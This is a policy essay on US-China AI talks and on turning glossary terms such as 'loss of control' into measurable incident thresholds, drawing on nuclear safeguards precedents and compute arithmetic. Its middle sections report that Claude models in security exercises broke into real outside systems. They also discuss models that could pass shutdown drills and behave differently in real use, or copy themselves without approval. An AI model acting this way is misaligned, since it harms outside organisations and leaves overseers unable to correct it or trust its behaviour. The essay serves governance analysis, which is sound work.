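Secretary of State Marco Rubio was cautious even before the Shenzhen meeting. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him on 10 November describing talks "at a technical level" in which each side had heard the other's view, but there was nothing to announce. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that nine days later the two presidents took opposite positions on international AI rules.

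Rivalry over AI may also displace the talks. The American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese models in the interview in which he praised the military agreement. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) doubted that the wider thaw would survive such measures and an unfinished tariff deal. Xiao, who wants the talks to succeed, has similar fears. She also criticises her own government for not publishing a clear agenda, which has let the United States shape most of the public discussion.

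These are good reasons to doubt that the two countries will soon agree on common regulation. They are weaker reasons to doubt an incident channel, which the two sides can use without much trust in each other and which is most valuable when relations are bad. The slow pace of the talks is a more direct problem. Searches in early December 2026 found no report that the round due in November had taken place, and no sign that officials had begun work on a shared list of terms. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

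## Whether glossary entries could define AI thresholds

If American and Chinese officials start defining "serious loss of control" or a reportable incident, the two AI glossaries are the closest they have to a first draft. None of the entries would work as a threshold today. Officials could turn a few into thresholds, mostly by replacing a term's description with a test that both governments would answer the same way, even if they distrust each other.

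### What a usable definition needs

An ordinary definition only has to help a reader understand a word. A threshold definition has to let two officials in different capitals, reading different languages, decide whether the same event crossed the line. That takes six things:

- a property that someone can observe, such as the mass of a metal
- a number, or a test with a yes-or-no answer
- an agreed way of measuring
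- a rule for borderline cases, including attempts to split one large thing into several small ones
- texts that cover the same cases in each language
- a person or body with the authority to change the definition

Nuclear diplomats have managed this at least twice, once in a glossary without legal force and once in a binding treaty.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

IAEA inspectors need to know how much missing material should worry them. Their unit is the "significant quantity". The IAEA (2022) defines it in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". On its own, that phrase would be as hard to apply as anything in the AI glossaries, since two governments could argue for years about what cannot be excluded. The IAEA avoids the argument by adding figures:

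| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Inspectors can measure all of these. They plan their work at each plant so they can conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period. The IAEA glossary also has a term, "protracted diversion", for taking a significant quantity in small amounts over time, such as one kilogram of plutonium a month for eight months.

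A second set of figures covers "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel. The IAEA uses these estimates to decide how quickly it has to detect a loss.

The 8 kg figure is partly a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA, which is already short of money, adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so member states treat any change as political. The uranium figures have not changed since the glossary's first edition in 1980.

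The IAEA also states that its glossary "has no legal status" and should not be used to settle disputes over definitions in safeguards agreements. The P5 Working Group wrote a similar disclaimer. Yet the 8 kg figure affects how often inspectors visit plants, because the IAEA built its inspection routine around it and countries accepted inspections in separate, binding agreements.

Translation was fairly easy too. The IAEA translated its terms into its official languages, German and Japanese, and a figure in kilograms needs no translation. (It can still suffer in copying. Moore's version of the table gives uranium-233 in two places where the IAEA has uranium-235.)

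### Warheads in English and Russian

The United States and Russia made their definitions legally binding in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces. They concluded the treaty in English and Russian, and both had to ratify it, as *New START* on Kris Yotam's wiki records. The two texts were equally authentic, so neither side could claim that the version in its own language prevailed.

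New START let each side deploy up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the "detailed definitions and counting rules" that made these limits workable. Each warhead actually on a deployed missile counted as one, and each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. A force of ten missiles with three warheads each and five bombers therefore had 35 warheads under the treaty.

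The bomber rule was deliberately inaccurate. Bombers do not normally sit on the runway with nuclear weapons aboard, so inspectors would have had little to count. The rule worked because an American and a Russian looking at the same force would reach the same total. A missile stayed in the count until its owner had converted or eliminated it by the procedures in the treaty's protocol, so a government could not remove it just by announcing that it was out of service.

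A joint commission dealt with questions about applying the treaty. None of this could preserve the treaty once relations collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Good definitions prevent disputes over what counts under an agreement, but they don't make states want one.

### How the AI entries measure up

Four glossary entries seem the likeliest candidates for thresholds:

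| | Loss of control | Controllability | AI cluster | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable property | Partly | Yes, in a drill | Yes | Only after the disaster |
| Number or test | No | No | No | 20% of people or 50% of infrastructure |
| Way of measuring | No | No | No | No |
| Rule for borderline cases | No | No | No | No |
| Matching texts | No | No | Chinese text only | Unknown |

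Each team can update its own entries, but nobody has the authority to update both.

"AI cluster" describes physical equipment, which is an advantage because people can count it. But the Chinese entry, by Tsinghua CISS, sets no minimum size, so a desktop computer with two suitable processors would arguably qualify. The American team put robot swarms under the same heading, so the Chinese definition has no American counterpart to compare it with.

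The American entry for catastrophic risk has figures, but they measure the size of the disaster. A government would want a threshold it could detect before half its infrastructure stopped working. The entry also defines the *risk* of such an event without giving a probability. Read strictly, it would cover a system with a one-in-a-million chance of permanently harming 68 million Americans, along with many ordinary military systems. Negotiators would need to add a probability, such as "more than one chance in a thousand per year", but there is no accepted way to measure this for an AI system.

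Controllability is the most promising of the four. The Chinese entry says that people must be able to suspend and terminate a system, among other things, and engineers could test termination. They might give the stop command at random moments in 100 trials and pass the system only if it never began a new action more than ten seconds later. The American team put deactivation under "governability", so the two sides would first have to agree on a heading, but that should be quick.

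A more serious weakness of the drill is that it measures only what the system does in drills. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, ran into this problem in 2026, after its pre-release tests had failed to show how badly one model could behave. Anthropic calls building tests that represent behaviour in real use "an open research problem". A system that recognised the drill might stop on command and then behave differently in real use.

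Loss of control is the hardest to repair. The American team relied on "unable" and the Chinese team on "effective", and both words require judgement. The phrase also has older meanings outside AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that it can refer to a skidding car in the motor industry and to the spread of a latent infection in pharmaceuticals. In American defence documents it can mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon. An American officer might therefore understand the phrase in a third sense, which neither AI glossary mentions.

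The entry closest in form to a threshold is the one on China's five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. The features work as a checklist, and most can be judged yes or no. But it is unclear whether a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, and a rule for borderline cases should settle that.

Both glossaries also lack three terms that negotiators would probably want: artificial general intelligence (AGI), "frontier model" (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and training compute (the number of calculations that go into training a model). AGI would be very hard to define in a way that both sides could test. "Frontier model" is awkward because a model can lose the label without changing, as more capable models appear. Training compute is the easiest to define, and two legislatures have already used it.

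### A 29-day training run

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

Consider a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the training run uses 40% of their capacity:

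100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run would pass the European figure in just under three days. These results depend on choices that two governments could easily make differently:

| Counting method or equipment | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| As above | 29 days |
| Count what the chips could do, not what they did | 12 days |
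| Use less precise arithmetic, at which the chips run twice as fast | 14 days |
| Use half as many chips | 58 days |

A state that counted capacity would report a crossing on day 12, while a state that counted actual operations would not do so until more than two weeks later. The two laws already differ in a similar way. If a developer did part of the training in integer arithmetic, those operations would clearly count under the Californian wording but might not under the European wording. Negotiators would therefore need a counting rule as exact as the one for bombers.

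The 29 days also matter for inspections, much as conversion times do for the IAEA. If officials visited the data centre every 30 days, a developer could start a run after one visit and finish it before the next. Meters or continuous records would be safer than visits.

If the same equipment were divided between two sites with 50,000 chips each, a limit on training compute could still apply, because officials would add up all the operations that went into the model, wherever they took place. But a rule that required each country to declare every AI cluster with more than 60,000 chips would cover the sites only if they counted as one cluster. Under the Chinese definition, they do if they are "subject to unified control" (遵循统一控制 in the Chinese edition by Tsinghua CISS).

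Control could mean the software that assigns work to the chips, or the company that owns them:

| Arrangement | Control by software | Control by ownership |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains one model across both sites | One cluster | One cluster |
| One company trains a separate model at each site | Two clusters | One cluster |
| Two companies train at separate sites and regularly combine the results into one model | Unclear | Two clusters |

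The software reading fits the technical standard better, since the entry is about computing units and describes servers as "nodes". But it would let a company avoid declaring its sites by running them separately on the day of an inspection and joining them afterwards. The ownership reading would prevent this but would not cover the two companies, whose joint model might be what the rule was meant to catch.

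Drafters could solve most of this by adding a sentence that counts sites together if they helped train the same model in the previous 90 days. The rule would cover the first and third arrangements, whoever owned the chips, but not the second, in which nobody is building anything larger than one site could produce.

### Models that broke into real systems

Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are a good test of the term "loss of control" because the facts are fairly well known. Anthropic disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the fourth later. In each, a Claude model was practising attacks on a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and the model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

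Anthropic concluded in September that the models had been misaligned. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the exercise. But they pursued only the tasks they had been given, and the company found no attempt by them to hide their actions or evade oversight. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

The American definition requires that humans be unable to direct or oversee the system. Anthropic's staff could presumably have stopped any of the runs if they had noticed, so the definition most likely doesn't cover the incidents. A critic could reply that in practice nobody was overseeing the models. The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records afterwards, and the fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Misalignment alone would not meet the definition,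 because the definition treats it only as a possible cause.

The Chinese definition probably covers the incidents. Its first half applies when a system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, and nobody at Anthropic intended an attack on a real organisation. One could reasonably argue the opposite, since the models were told to find a hidden piece of information and tried to find it, and their instructions never specified which systems were off limits. But the second half of the definition requires effective oversight, and it is hard to call oversight effective when it takes months to notice a break-in. Oddly, the incidents do not fit the Chinese entry's category of "behavioural" loss of control, which requires physical consequences.

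Stix and colleagues collected several rival definitions of loss of control. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A 2025 statement from Shanghai by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, requires that there be catastrophic and existential risks.

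| Definition of loss of control | Covers the incidents? |
|---|---|
| American glossary | Probably not |
| Chinese glossary, general definition | Probably |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | No |
| IDAIS, Shanghai | No |

If the two governments had promised in 2025 to report any loss of control, Beijing could reasonably have expected Washington to call about these incidents, and Washington could just as reasonably have decided not to.

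Anthropic also changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. This change would have affected whether the incidents crossed a threshold based on misalignment, but not whether they crossed one based on unauthorised access to a real computer.

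A single company also held the evidence. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, which no foreign government could have examined. It then gave METR, an independent American group that evaluates AI models, broad access to investigate. Any threshold for AI behaviour would have to include similar access for outside investigators, since a definition is of little use to a state that cannot find out whether anyone has crossed the threshold.

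### Other candidate wording

Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 produced some of the best alternative wording. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve itself, and that this covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. This is much closer to a usable test than the American glossary, which mentions self-replication without defining it, because investigators can usually establish whether a person approved something.

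The other Beijing red lines depend on adjectives and adverbs. No system should "unduly" increase its power or "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. According to Silicon UK, the line on cyberattacks applies to those that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The Anthropic models carried out attacks by themselves, but whether they crossed this line depends on how much loss counts as serious.

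The red lines also mostly prohibit abilities. A model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack would cross the line even if it never launched one. This suits scientists who want to prevent disasters, but two governments would find it easier to agree that an attack had happened than that a model was capable of one.

The Beijing wording has an early political advantage. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That enthusiasm does not mean the officials would accept the text. A later expert meeting covered subjects such as autonomous control of critical infrastructure and military escalation, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) cautions that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among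 participants".

The World Economic Forum (2025) offers a plainer behavioural rule: AI systems must not break into computer systems. This covers the Anthropic incidents without any debate about intentions or losses. It would also forbid a security company from using AI to test a client's defences with the client's consent, so it needs the word "unauthorised".

The compute thresholds in European and Californian law are the easiest to measure, and both laws provide for reviewing them. The European Commission can change its figure, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the state's definitions need updating. European developers can also argue that a model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, which is sensible for borderline cases. But compute measures the effort that went into a model rather than the danger it poses. A small model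 trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a chatbot that took a hundred times as much computing. The thresholds are therefore better used as a reason to examine a model than as proof that something has gone wrong.

Apollo Research approached loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix and colleagues took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed them on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm. They then proposed three bands:

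- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

The Anthropic incidents would most likely count as deviations. The bands would give officials a starting point for defining a "serious" case, the Yuyuan Tantian commentary's word. Persistence is especially useful because a brief failure calls for a different response from one that nobody can stop.

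The bands would not work as triggers, though. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes them as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The upper limit of a deviation comes from the economic losses that American agencies use to identify a national-level event, and China would surely want a say in that figure. Stix and colleagues also omitted gradual human disempowerment from the scale because it was too uncertain, so the scale does not cover people slowly losing influence without any single disaster.

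### A possible first draft

Officials could combine the better parts of these texts. For the incident channel, a first threshold might read: "An AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer, and no person had instructed it to enter that computer." Testing this against cases shows what it would do:

| Case | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A model in a test breaks into an outside company | Yes |
| A security firm's model tests a client's network with the client's consent | No |
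| A criminal tells a model to attack a hospital | No |
| A model copies itself to a server that its developer rents, without anyone's approval | No |

The third case is misuse, which would need a separate entry. The fourth is a gap, because the developer is entitled to use the server but never approved the copy. Adding the Beijing wording on replication would close this gap.

In the Chinese text, the usual word for gaining access to a computer, 访问, also means visiting a website, so the entry would rely heavily on 未经授权 ("unauthorised") to show that it meant a break-in. Before signing, each side should translate the other's text back, and both should mark the same cases as covered. The governments would also have to decide how soon after discovery a break-in must be reported, and whether one that lasted two seconds should be reported at all.

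This draft uses almost none of the wording in either glossary, but the glossaries would still have helped by showing which words to avoid. An official who had compared the two entries on 失控 would know not to base a promise on "loss of control" alone. The mix-up over "clusters" is a good reason to write "servers" or "drones" instead. For controllability, a draft could use the Chinese list of things people must be able to do almost unchanged, with a test added for each.

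### The case for starting from a glossary, and three objections

The existing entries are free for officials to use and reflect several years of argument. The rival states may also agree on more than their rivalry suggests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, citing, among other things, frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates and laws in Brazil and South Korea. But governments can worry about the same general danger and still disagree over which events it includes, so this is a reason to compare their definitions and doesn't show that they already match.

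Dong argues that defining AI risk is itself a contest, which is one objection to defining AI thresholds in a glossary. She contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose dangers, such as blast and radiation, she calls "stark, objective". She thinks definitions of AGI and unacceptable risk will shape markets and even the world order.

The contrast is too sharp. The physics of plutonium is objective, but choosing 8 kg over 4 kg is a judgment that affects budgets and how often inspectors visit. States have nevertheless used the figure for decades. Dong is right that definitions create winners and losers. A low compute threshold would first burden whoever has the most chips, and a strict rule on models that anyone can download would heavily burden Chinese developers. Each side is therefore likely to prefer the measure that burdens the other.

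But Dong mainly objects to a unified framework for governing AI risk, which she calls "neither achievable nor necessary". Two governments can agree that a break-in warrants a telephone call without agreeing on what the greatest risk from AI is. Her argument is a good reason to keep thresholds narrow and to choose ones that burden both sides about equally.

Another objection is that disclaimers make the definitions meaningless. The P5 refused even a political commitment to their definitions, and the Brookings Institution offers none of its entries as official. The IAEA's experience suggests that this matters less than it seems to, because a definition can guide decisions if an institution uses it in its routine work. The comparison is limited, though, because the IAEA had inspectors and binding agreements, while the AI incident channel still has no announced staff. Once the channel has duty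 officers, using a definition every week would do more to establish it than deleting the disclaimer.

The objection that models change faster than definitions is harder to answer. Anthropic built a simulated version of its worst incident and ran several models through it. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A threshold based on one model's behavior could be out of date within months. Thresholds based on compute would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below a threshold still set at 10²⁶. The IAEA could leave its uranium figures unchanged from 1980 because the properties of uranium did not change.

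Thresholds based on events last longer than those based on abilities, since breaking into someone's computer is the same event whichever model does it. For figures that become outdated, the two governments could set a review date and keep the old figure in force until both accept a new one. If a review failed, they would still have an outdated rule, which is better than losing the rule altogether, as happened to the limits on warheads when New START expired. This isn't possible under the present arrangement, in which each team edits its own glossary when it likes, so somebody would have to be responsible for both texts.
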